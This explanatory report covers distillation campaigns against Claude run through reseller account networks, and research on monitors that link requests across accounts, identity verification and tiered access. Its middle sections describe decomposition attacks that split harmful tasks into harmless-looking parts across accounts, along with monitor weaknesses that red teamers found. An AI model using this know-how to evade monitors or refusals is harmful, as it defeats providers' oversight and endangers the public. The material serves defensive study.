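The accused companies mostly reached Claude through proxy resellers, also called "transfer stations". The resellers' other customers include people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' unrelated requests. A reviewer who opened one account might see a student's essay, a programmer's bug and a few requests from a distillation campaign.

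Mixing also makes it harder to tell who is responsible. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba used, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A shared account is good evidence that the companies used the same reseller, but weak evidence that they were working together.

Resellers open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, and use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. Victims of these thefts can complain, but sometimes only late. Anthropic describes a criminal, suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key belongs to an account with an honest history, so the sensible response is to cancel the key without banning the customer.

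When Anthropic banned accounts in the campaigns it disclosed in February, replacements appeared within hours, according to Just Security. The resellers used both Anthropic's own service and cloud platforms, so no single ban could cut them off. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a whole network before acting, rather than banning accounts one at a time. Singapore's investigators face a similar choice between prosecuting individual money mules and pursuing the people who recruit them.

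The advisory also recommends giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. A distiller who doesn't know about the change has no reason to switch accounts. But The Next Web objects that an innocent customer would also get worse answers and have no way to know. A ban at least gives that customer something to appeal. A provider should therefore require strong evidence before degrading answers, even though this looks milder than a ban.

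### Twenty-six exchanges a day, or 850

The June figures look ordinary when spread evenly over the accounts. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges average 1,152 for each of the 25,000 accounts, or about 26 a day over 45 days, which a person using a chatbot for work could easily reach. The September peak was far higher. More than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of about 850 each, or one every 100 seconds, day and night.

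Anthropic gives the peak and the 3,500 accounts in the same sentence, so they probably refer to the same time. The 3,500 can't be the total for the campaign, because the first pool alone had nearly 5,000 accounts. The 151 million exchanges cover three months, so dividing them by 3,500 wouldn't give the average per account.

The difference between 26 and 850 doesn't prove that the accounts changed their behaviour. The June average is calculated as if every account was active for all 45 days. If Anthropic banned each account after three days, each sent an average of 384 exchanges a day while it was open. The average also hides differences between accounts. If a tenth of them carried nine tenths of the traffic over the full period, those accounts sent about 230 exchanges a day each and the rest fewer than three.

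Anthropic's other figures give an even wider range:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Alibaba, June disclosure | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Zhipu, extraction of reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 282 |
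| Alibaba, peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | 850 |

These averages hold only if the listed accounts carried all the listed traffic, and they leave out any requests from a reseller's other customers. Even so, a per-user threshold of 100 exchanges a day would flag the average account in only the last two rows. It would also flag many honest programmers, because software that uses Claude to write code can make hundreds of requests in an afternoon.

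The figures also suggest that reporting the campaign didn't stop it. The June and September totals for Alibaba overlap from 1 May to 5 June, so they can't be added together. But even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter fell within those weeks, the September total includes another 122 million. Spread over the eight weeks to the end of July, these average about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the rate in the letter. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later found more of the earlier traffic, in which case its first count missed a great deal.

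### What AI companies tell each other

Each provider sees only its own part of a campaign. The advisory says the Chinese companies "deliberately distribute operations across multiple providers, platforms, and pathways", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*.

The main channel for warnings between AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its director, Meserole (2026), lists six members: the four founders, Amazon and Meta. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that the members signed in March 2025 to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their models. The threat information can include suspected attackers and technical signs of an attack, according to the forum's *Progress Update*.

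In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation. The Forum's members do not include SpaceXAI, whose Grok models were also a target, or any start-ups. Developers can also brief the government voluntarily, but Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer legal protection for those who share information.

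Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so if several AI companies agreed to refuse the same customer, that customer might sue them for organising a boycott. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites testimony from Meserole that antitrust concerns made members cautious even about discussing ways to detect distillation, and kept them from discussing countermeasures at all. The companies therefore seem to share clues but avoid agreeing on a response.

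US banks that warn each other about suspected money laundering under section 314(b) are protected from lawsuits, but no law clearly protects AI companies that warn each other about distillation. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cybersecurity threats without breaking antitrust law, but a Just Security article argues that it doesn't cover the newer risks from AI. A bill introduced on 23 July 2026 would extend similar protection to sharing information about those risks. To qualify, companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address the risks that the bill lists. The article supports the bill, and its authors' institute advised the sponsors' offices on it.

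The bill would cover distillation that seriously threatens national security, if it is done by companies from China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. It would also cover biological weapons, serious cyberattacks and some other large risks. It does not seem to cover warnings about ordinary criminals, such as people who run romance scams through several AI companies.

Even with legal permission, companies would have to decide what to share. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggests account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Changing one word of a prompt changes its hash completely, so shared hashes would miss reworded requests. They could still catch a fixed instruction like the one in Alibaba's campaign if companies hashed that part separately. The advisory also calls for more sharing, but SecureWorld points out that it doesn't say who should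 organise the sharing or what legal protection the companies would have.

### Misuse that doesn't need volume

Distillation is a relatively easy test of account linking because it takes many requests. A reseller would have needed about 128,000 active accounts to carry the Alibaba traffic described in the June disclosure at only five exchanges per account per day. Someone who wants help with one harmful project might need only forty requests, which four accounts could send in a week at fewer than two a day each.

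A large network also gives investigators many more chances to find a careless link between accounts. A network of 25,000 accounts contains about 312 million pairs, while a group of four contains six. If any two accounts run by the same group had a 1 in 100,000 chance of sharing a payment card, device or address that gives them away, the large network would contain about 3,100 such links and the small group would probably contain none.

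Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A company that chose its questions more carefully could use fewer accounts and leave less evidence.

On the other hand, rare misuse can become easier to find if it passes through a large reseller. Anthropic describes a newly opened account with a randomly generated email address and logins through proxies that a network of banned accounts had also used. The account turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had spent about an hour using Claude to draft a grant application for research on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. Such research can help make a virus either weaker or more dangerous, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists it describes meant harm.

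The classifiers had not blocked the conversation, so the connection to banned accounts was an important warning sign. But it identified the reseller, and banning the reseller's account doesn't stop the customer from going to another reseller. In a separate case, Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where it isn't available, and the operator returned within days. A person who used a few accounts with no connection to a reseller would not have left this clue.

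## Experiments with monitors that compare accounts

Four accounts may send a total of forty requests for one project without sharing a payment card, device or address. A provider might still recognise the project by reading the requests together. Researchers have tested this with simulated attacks, which let them count what a detector misses, as simulated money laundering does.

### Comparing one user's conversations

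Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much an attacker gains by splitting up a harmful task and how hard the parts are to detect. (The paper's earlier title was *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*.) They assume that the attacker has a weak model without safeguards, and can also query a strong model that refuses harmful requests. They define *misuse uplift* as

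uplift = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak),

where *r*(attack) is the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and *r*(weak) is the share the weak model completes alone.

Tasks that the weak model can already do show no uplift, so the researchers needed hard ones. They generated 4,800 biology questions and kept the 50 that several strong models answered the same way, safety-trained models refused to answer, and weak models usually got wrong.

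When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly, because it refused nearly all of them. When the attacker split each question into harmless-looking parts, the figure rose to 50.6%. But the weak model alone scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing on multiple-choice questions with four options. The uplift over the weak model alone was therefore about 25 percentage points, roughly half the increase from 1.3% to 50.6%.

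The researchers measured detectability by giving single requests to Llama Guard, a freely available safety classifier. They report its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, but only 0.60 on the parts of split questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

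The researchers then built a monitor that keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from each user's whole history and has a language model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the smaller, specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so collecting the evidence helped much more when a capable model assessed it.

A monitor with an AUC of 0.86 can still raise many false alarms. When the researchers set a threshold that caught 90% of harmful users, precision was between 13% and 19%, so more than four in five flagged users were innocent. The paper lists false positive rates of 81% to 87%, but these appear to be the share of flagged users who were innocent, rather than the share of innocent users who were flagged, because each figure is exactly one minus the precision.

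This monitor needs all of a person's requests to come from one identifiable account, so distributed misuse can still get past it.

### Grouping requests from different accounts

In 2026, Brown and colleagues described a monitor that keeps one memory for all accounts. In their simulated attacks, an AI model divided a hacking exercise among other AI models in separate accounts, and none of those models received the whole task. A standard monitor, which checks one conversation at a time, caught only about 20% of these attacks, compared with nearly all attacks that took place within a single conversation.

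The new monitor handles each request as follows:

1. A standard monitor scores the request from 0 to 1 for suspiciousness.
2. Another model turns the conversation into a vector, a long list of numbers. Conversations about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. The system compares this vector with the centre of each existing cluster of conversations and picks the closest. If even the closest is too different, the system starts a new cluster. Otherwise it adds the conversation and moves the cluster's centre slightly towards it.
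4. The cluster keeps a store of suspicious conversations, without duplicates and ranked by score.
5. If there is enough evidence, a second language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier conversations in the cluster, and allows or refuses it. If there isn't, the system allows the request without calling the second model.

A request can trigger the second model if its own score is high, but not high enough for an outright refusal. A cluster can also trigger it if the *k* highest scores add up to more than a set total and at least *k* stored conversations each exceed a minimum score.

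Suppose *k* is 4, the total is 2.0 and the minimum is 0.4. Four conversations from four accounts score 0.5, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6. None is alarming on its own, but together they add up to 2.15, so the second model reviews them. Twenty conversations that score 0.1 each also add up to 2.0, but they do not trigger a review because the system counts only the top four. This keeps a popular, harmless topic from triggering reviews just because many people ask about it.

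While banks can trace a chain of money mules through the transfers between their accounts, this monitor links conversations by similar content. Two conversations in the same cluster are about related things, but different people may have written them. Being in a cluster may justify refusing a request, but it is weak grounds for banning everyone in it.

### Why clusters are cheaper than pairs

Grouping conversations into clusters reduces the number of comparisons needed to find related ones. Comparing every pair among a million conversations would take about 500 billion comparisons, and the system would have to update the result whenever a new request arrived. Comparing only the new request with all the earlier conversations would still take a million. If those conversations form 2,000 clusters, the system can compare the request with each cluster instead, which takes 2,000 comparisons.

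The cost of one request is roughly

*S* + *dM* + *M* log *M* + *qC*,

where *S* is the cost of the standard monitor, *d* the length of each vector and *M* the number of clusters. The second term covers the comparisons and the third the sorting of the results. *C* is the cost of the second language model, and *q* is 1 if the system calls that model and 0 if it doesn't. *C* is large, but *q* is almost always 0.

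The reduction in comparisons depends on having far fewer clusters than conversations. If every conversation were unusual enough to start its own cluster, the monitor would again have to compare each request with all the others. The system limits the number of clusters by merging those that overlap.

AI companies already save money in a similar way when they judge single exchanges. In Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes the flagged ones to a classifier that uses more. The first classifier can have more false positives because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

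The extra delay also falls on only a few requests. The cross-account monitor took almost no longer than a standard one for about 99% of requests. The remaining 1% had to wait for the second model, which would be about 10,000 requests a day on a service that receives a million.

### How many campaigns the monitor caught

The researchers hid 50 attack campaigns among harmless conversations and repeated the test five times with different harmless ones.

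| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100, with a lower threshold | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100, with a lower threshold | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The ranges cover several settings of the monitor. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses at least one of its harmful requests, so the attacker may already have received useful answers and may be able to continue from other accounts. The false positive rate is the share of benign conversations in which the monitor refuses something.

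At a rate of 1.47%, a service would wrongly refuse requests in 14,700 of every million innocent conversations. To catch 85% of campaigns, the standard monitor would disrupt about 90,000 innocent conversations per million. The cross-account monitor would roughly halve that to 43,000, which a provider would probably still find far too many.

The cross-account monitor also detected campaigns earlier. With a hundred benign conversations per harmful one, it reduced the paper's measure of time to detection from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. A missed campaign counts as detected at the very end, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns. In this setting, the cross-account monitor missed 15% of campaigns, compared with about 32% for the standard monitor.

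### Why real traffic would be harder

One simulated stream contained 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 benign ones. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would wrongly refuse requests in about 400 of the benign conversations. If the harmful conversations made up all 50 campaigns, the monitor would catch about 33 campaigns and disrupt about 12 benign conversations for each one caught.

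Harmful conversations are probably much rarer on a real service. If they were 1 in 10,000, the same 272 would be among about 2.7 million others. Even if the monitor still caught 33 campaigns, it would disrupt about 40,000 innocent conversations, or about 1,200 for each campaign caught.

The monitor might well catch fewer attacks when there is more benign traffic. Brown and colleagues report that its advantage over the standard monitor narrows as benign traffic grows very large, but their main figures show the fall in detection more clearly than the narrowing. The lead was between 6 and 12 percentage points with ten benign conversations per harmful one, and about 11 points with a hundred, though the false positive rates differed. There is still good reason to expect the lead to shrink, because more traffic brings more innocent conversations that resemble part of an attack, and these can push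 the real evidence out of the short list that the second model reads.

The benign conversations came from public collections of coding and web-browsing tasks, which may be easier to tell apart from hacking than real traffic is. The researchers also counted the hacking exercises as forbidden, although students and security professionals train with them. According to the second model's instructions, the policy can block legitimate defensive work.

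Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025. A current model would probably judge the evidence better, but attackers can use stronger models too.

### An unexpected result with jailbreaks

Six people spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They could see its scores and clusters, and made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user identities. Their work exposed two weaknesses. Related requests sometimes ended up in neighbouring clusters, so the researchers changed the system to consult several clusters at once. Ambiguous conversations also stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms, which the researchers reduced by removing duplicates and showing the second model only the most suspicious cases.

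The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which the researchers hadn't designed it to do. People seldom succeed with their first jailbreak, so they try variations, often in new sessions and under new identities. Ten variations in the same cluster form a pattern, even though each may look like a strange but innocent request on its own. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. A longer history within the same conversation helped only at first.

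As in card testing, failed attempts help reveal the attack. This also supports Anthropic's decision to store conversations for 30 days. But the monitor can't rely on failed attempts if an attacker already has a method that works.

The monitor caught 82% of the sessions in which the testers tried to mislead the second model itself. Anyone who copies this design also has to protect that model, since its input includes text written by the people being monitored.

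### TwinGate: a monitor that ignores accounts

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider has no reliable information about who sent a request. Its system compares each request with all the requests it has stored, using two small models that turn text into vectors.

The first model represents the literal meaning of a request. If a new request is almost the same as an earlier one, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision. This prevents a common, harmless question from causing a false alarm each time someone asks it.

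The second model deals with requests that have little in common on the surface. The researchers trained it on harmful projects that other models had split into parts. Training moved the vectors for parts of the same project closer together and moved the vectors for harmless requests away from them. As a result, two questions on different subjects can get similar vectors if they serve the same harmful purpose. TwinGate refuses a new request if its vector is close enough to that of any stored request. It can't recognise a project from its first request this way, but when it caught one, it took 2.65 requests on average.

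TwinGate stopped at least one request in more than 76% of harmful projects, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. That rate is per request, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.47% per conversation that Brown and colleagues reported. If a conversation has ten requests and the errors are independent, a rate of 0.2% per request means about 2% of innocent conversations contain a wrong refusal.

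When an automated attacker could adapt to the results of its earlier attempts, TwinGate reduced its success rate from 99% to about 9%. An attacker with full knowledge of the system succeeded 18% of the time. A rival monitor that checked a fixed window of recent requests flagged more than 10% of benign ones.

TwinGate is also fast. On a server with four graphics processors, it handled more than 1,700 requests a second, and 99% of the checks took less than 0.3 seconds. Memory is a tighter limit. One 40-gigabyte processor can store about 6 million requests, which would fill up in 100 minutes at 1,000 requests a second. TwinGate can merge similar requests, and it remained accurate with room for only a quarter of the traffic, so the same memory would last nearly seven hours.

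At the same rate, 30 days of traffic would be about 2.6 billion requests and need roughly 110 such processors. A large provider could afford that, but it might get many more false positives, because TwinGate refuses any request that resembles even one stored request, and chance resemblances are more common in a larger store. The accuracy test used about a tenth of a dataset of 3.6 million requests, far less than a month of traffic at a large provider.

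### Different tests and different false alarms

Khilar tested another kind of monitor, which looks for groups of accounts whose questions shift in the same direction during a week. The tests used simulated distillation campaigns, in which 50 accounts together sent about 1,640 requests a week. In the final test, on 17 weeks of real chat logs not used in the design, three versions of the monitor caught between 86% and 100% of the simplest campaigns. In earlier tests, monitors that judged one account at a time caught almost none.

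The results of these experiments are hard to compare because each counts something different:

| Monitor | Caught | False positives | Harmful share of the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 2026 | 65.8% of campaigns | 1.47% of conversations | About 1% of conversations |
| Sun and colleagues | Over 76% of harmful projects | Under 0.2% of requests | About 1% of tasks |
| Khilar, simplest campaigns | 86% to 100% | About 2% of samples of a week's traffic | 14% to 50% of accounts |

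A common test would help, and *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) offers a candidate. It includes 26 types of attack whose evidence is spread over many sessions.

The last column of the table shows a serious limitation of Khilar's monitor. When the campaign's accounts were 2.5% of the total or less, no version both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. A campaign with fifty accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05% of the total.

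Choosing the threshold was difficult too. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) proposes comparing a whole window of traffic with normal traffic, because each request in a campaign may look plausible on its own. When Khilar ran such a test with a threshold meant to give a false alarm rate of 1%, the actual rate was 11.6%. Ordinary users' interests change from week to week, so a threshold based on past traffic can soon be out of date.

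The monitors also couldn't distinguish distillation from honest testing. When Khilar simulated customers running a standard set of maths questions from three or ten accounts, one version of the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks. A reviewer would have to find out who the customers were and why they were asking the questions.

### Using timing to find the remaining accounts

When one of Khilar's monitors raised a correct alarm, at least 94% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses the timing of requests to look for the accounts that were missed.

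Suppose that eight copies of a program share forty accounts, and each copy waits for an answer before sending its next request. No more than eight accounts are ever busy at once, and when one goes quiet, another soon becomes active. Forty unrelated people don't take turns like this. The method measures the difference with the ratio

*R* = Var(*N*) / Σ Var(*X*ᵢ),

where *X*ᵢ is the number of requests that account *i* has in progress and *N* is the total for the group. For unrelated accounts, *R* is about 1. If each of the eight copies is busy 80% of the time and picks accounts at random, *R* is about 0.2, because the total hardly varies while the individual accounts keep starting and stopping.

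Starting from 20% of a group's accounts, the method ranked the other accounts with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes for several kinds of sharing. For other kinds of sharing, some scores were only 0.64 to 0.81. A provider could get the first accounts from a classifier that reads the requests. Khilar cites Anthropic's October 2026 figures, which say that the company's distillation classifiers often ban accounts within two hours and have a false positive rate below 0.1%.

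Even a good ranking is a poor basis for automatic bans. In one test, the AUC was 0.94, but when the method selected as many accounts as the group contained, only 72% of them belonged to the group. The easiest group to find was a simulated legitimate company that shared its work among ten accounts. The AUC for that group was 1.00, and every account the method selected belonged to the company.

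## Identity checks and the limits of linking accounts

A monitor that compares accounts needs some clue that their requests belong together, such as similar content or unusual timing. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that if an attacker leaves no such clue and the provider has no reliable way to recognise its users, the provider can stop the attacker only by refusing innocent people too.

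### Identical requests from different people

Suppose a forbidden program consists of three ordinary parts, each of which programmers often request on its own. On the same day, three new accounts each request a different part. The accounts may belong to three strangers with harmless projects, or to one person who combines the answers on a home computer. The provider's records look the same in both cases, because the only difference is what happens to the answers after they leave the service. A better classifier therefore wouldn't help distinguish the two cases from those records.

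The researchers calculated how well the best possible defender could do in this situation. They let it know exactly which requests supply which part of a forbidden task. An attacker who lacks one part can't finish, so the defender blocks only one part of each task and picks the part that the fewest innocent people request. Let *D* be the number of innocent requests for these chosen parts, added up over all the tasks, and let *B* be the average number of innocent requests that the defender blocks. If the attacker tries each request only once, the lowest possible rate of successful attacks is

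max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

The formula holds because the defender can't tell the requests apart. If it blocks the chosen parts with probability *r*, it stops the attacker with probability *r* but also blocks *rD* innocent requests on average. So *B* = *rD*, and the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − *r*, which equals 1 − *B*/*D*. If ten innocent users ask for the same part as the attacker, *D* is 10. A provider willing to block two of them on average lets 80% of attacks succeed, and it would have to block all ten to stop every attack.

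### The value of recognising a user

Sun and colleagues applied this to 91 forbidden programming tasks with 365 parts, and to 11,393 innocent requests for the same parts. Stopping all the one-attempt attacks meant blocking 17.5% of the innocent requests when every user looked new, but only about 0.8% when innocent users were recognisable over time.

The second figure is so low because the defender gives the sensitive part to users it recognises and blocks the first request for it from anyone unfamiliar. In the favourable test, all the innocent requests for a part came from one stable group, so the defender blocked only about one innocent request per task. It also blocked the attacker, who always arrived under a new identity. The burden therefore falls on innocent newcomers, because the defender can't tell them from the attacker until they have a history.

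Real users would probably fall between these extremes. The researchers also grouped the innocent requests at random and let the defender block 1% of them. In the median case, about 80% of attacks succeeded. Repeated attempts weaken the defence even in the favourable case, so a provider also needs to make it harder to try again or get a new identity.

Existing monitors did much worse than the ideal defender. The researchers adapted eight kinds, including TwinGate and the cross-account monitor, and allowed each to block at most 1% of the matching innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Within those limits, about 98% of attacks succeeded against the best monitor in the main test. Most monitors could recognise a request for a sensitive part, five of them with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99. But the AUC for telling the attacker's request from an innocent request for the same part was between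 0.49 and 0.54, close to chance.

These results depend on strict assumptions. The tasks were synthetic exercises, software generated the innocent requests, and nobody knows how real requests of this kind are distributed among users. Attackers also tend to leave some clues, as the distillers did when they reused payment methods. But the ideal defender knew every forbidden task and its parts in advance, which no provider does.

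The percentages also cover only innocent requests for the sensitive parts. If 1 in 1,000 innocent requests on a service were for such a part, blocking 17.5% of those would affect 175 of every million innocent requests. Most users would never notice, but those who did would often be programmers and security staff with good reasons to ask, which is an argument for letting them prove who they are.

### How banks and AI providers check identity

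Banks make identities stable by checking documents. US rules require a bank to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) cites this standard and suggests similar checks for people who want access to AI abilities with both harmless and harmful uses.

Helton's blog post about Anthropic's restrictions, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, divides a bank's know-your-customer work into three parts. The bank verifies a customer's identity before opening the account, establishes what normal activity looks like for that customer, and examines riskier customers more closely. Verifying identity lets the bank recognise the customer, and establishing normal activity provides the history that a new customer lacks.

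AI providers ask for much less when someone signs up. OpenAI no longer requires a phone number for ChatGPT, though developers need one to create their first API key, according to its page *What does phone verification look like?* Anthropic asks new Claude users for a phone number from a supported location, according to its page *Verify your phone number*.

Document checks apply to fewer people. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations to verify an identity document before using its advanced models through the API. 新智元 reports that one document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Verifying twenty organisations would therefore take twenty documents, or more than four years with one. But the analyst Avivah Litan points out in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) that the check covers the organisation rather than each of its users.

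Anthropic introduced identity checks in 2026 for a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Users show a passport, driving licence or national identity card to a camera, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may see an identity check when they use certain capabilities or during routine checks of the platform.

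Anthropic has also tied the checks to appeals. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that a company spokesman said in June that a new policy on identity documents applied to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. These users have to provide documents because Anthropic already suspects them, whereas a bank asks for documents before it has any suspicion. The check can help a user whom Anthropic has flagged by mistake, but it does little about distributed misuse, in which people try to keep every account from being flagged.

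### Verified access to riskier abilities

OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse fewer requests from security professionals who pass stricter checks. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak. According to OpenAI, an individual applicant must be at least 18, pay for a plan and protect the account with a hardware security key, a small device used to log in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the process also includes a government ID check and a know-your-customer check.

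Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. The two companies' tiers are roughly comparable:

| Level | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly defensive work, such as analysing malware | Daybreak Blue: individuals and organisations | Defense Access: individuals and organisations |
| Authorised testing of systems by attacking them | Daybreak Red: organisations | Red Team Access: organisations, up to 75 users |
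| Most restricted | GPT-6 Cyber: Red organisations with separate approval | Specialized Access: organisations that test critical systems such as power grids, up to 25 users |

Riskier access requires more evidence. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. For Red Team Access, a testing company needs proof such as a professional accreditation. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government. On OpenAI's newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, the standard safeguards still apply to Blue members, and only Red members get fewer refusals.

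Both companies also try to stop verified customers from acting as resellers. OpenAI forbids members to resell or pass on their access. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let a member's customers write their own requests to the model. It generally requires members to let it store their data. Where it allows API keys, they must be replaced at least every seven days. The criminal who used a stolen Claude key for about three weeks would have lost access much sooner under that rule.

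OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". They may not prevent distributed misuse, for example, because the attacker doesn't necessarily need verified access. If each part of a forbidden task looks harmless, the standard version of the model may supply it to anyone.

Tiered access could still help indirectly. Suppose eight of the ten innocent users in the earlier example get verified accounts. Only two innocent requests remain among the unverified ones, so *D* falls from 10 to 2. A provider willing to block two innocent requests could now stop every one-attempt attack, instead of 20% of them. This assumes the attacker can't get verified. The provider would also have to refuse some harmless-looking requests from unverified users, and the two people it blocks might have no documents or no time to apply.

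### Proposals for know-your-customer rules

Early proposals for identity checks concerned companies that rent out computing power. In 2023, GovAI's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* recommended that the US government have these companies identify their customers, to improve oversight of AI development and close gaps in export controls. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) discusses rules that the US Commerce Department proposed for foreign customers who train powerful models on American cloud services. These checks identify people who build models, so they do not reveal who is misusing an existing one.

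*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes sorting sensitive answers into categories and requiring different proof of identity or qualifications for each. For moderate risks, users would go through a commercial identity check costing less than $2 per user, mainly to deter misuse and create a record for later investigations. For high risks, users would need an existing professional certification. In one version of the design, a separate part of the model handles virology, and the provider's system checks whether the user has permission whenever that part becomes active.

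In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose a scheme for biological AI tools modelled on anti-money-laundering rules. They argue that filters work badly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do. Under their scheme, universities and other research institutions would vouch for their own scientists. The provider would compare the tool's outputs with known biological sequences and look for behaviour that doesn't fit the research a user has declared. They say the scheme needs no new law. It would work less well for independent scientists, who have no institution to vouch for them.

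*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes restricting only the most capable systems. Users would reach them through hosted services that check identity, keep logs and can withdraw access, so that every use can be traced to someone accountable.

### Real documents and invented people

Banks have checked identities for decades, but criminals still open accounts. One method is to use a synthetic identity, which combines real details, such as a child's social security number, with an invented name. The person named on the account doesn't exist, so no one notices the fraud the way a victim of ordinary identity theft might. Requiring a physical document and a live selfie makes this harder, but it doesn't stop a money mule, who passes the check with a genuine passport and then lets someone else use the account.

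Sellers already advertise accounts that have passed an identity check. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a wholesaler of TikTok accounts that labels some of them as verified under China's real-name rules. Such advertising suggests that buyers want verified accounts, but it doesn't prove that the accounts work.

An identity check also helps only the company that can see its result. When people use Claude through Amazon's cloud, that company is Amazon. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that services that route requests to several companies' models add another layer between the user and the model provider, since they can use their own credentials. If Anthropic verified every direct customer but these other routes stayed open, attackers could use them.

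The same person can also pass a check at several companies without any of them knowing about the others. Persona, the contractor that checks documents for Anthropic, also supplies age verification for ChatGPT, according to Biometric Update. In principle, it could notice that the same passport was used for accounts at both companies. But Anthropic promises that verification data stays between the user, Anthropic and its fraud prevention partners, except where the law requires disclosure. Comparing its users' documents with those of OpenAI's users would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

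### What a fake account costs

Even an imperfect check makes accounts more expensive. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what sellers charge for phone verification, the text message code that many services require from a new user. The index covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). The table gives average prices for the year to July 2025 and the total cost at those prices for a group of four accounts and for a network as large as that of the biggest known reseller of Claude access.

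| Country | Price per verification | 4 accounts | 20,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $19.72 | $98,600 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $12.96 | $64,800 |
| United States | $0.26 | $1.04 | $5,200 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $0.40 | $2,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $0.32 | $1,600 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. These prices do little to help a provider that accepts phone numbers from many countries, because a buyer can choose a number from a cheaper country. National bans have a similar weakness. After Russia banned registering accounts for other people, sellers stopped offering Russian verifications, but some kept operating from Russia and sold verifications from other countries.

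A platform's defences also affect the real price. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large seller and over 90% with another. The University of Cambridge attributes much of the difference to whether the seller used virtual numbers, which many platforms have learned to block.

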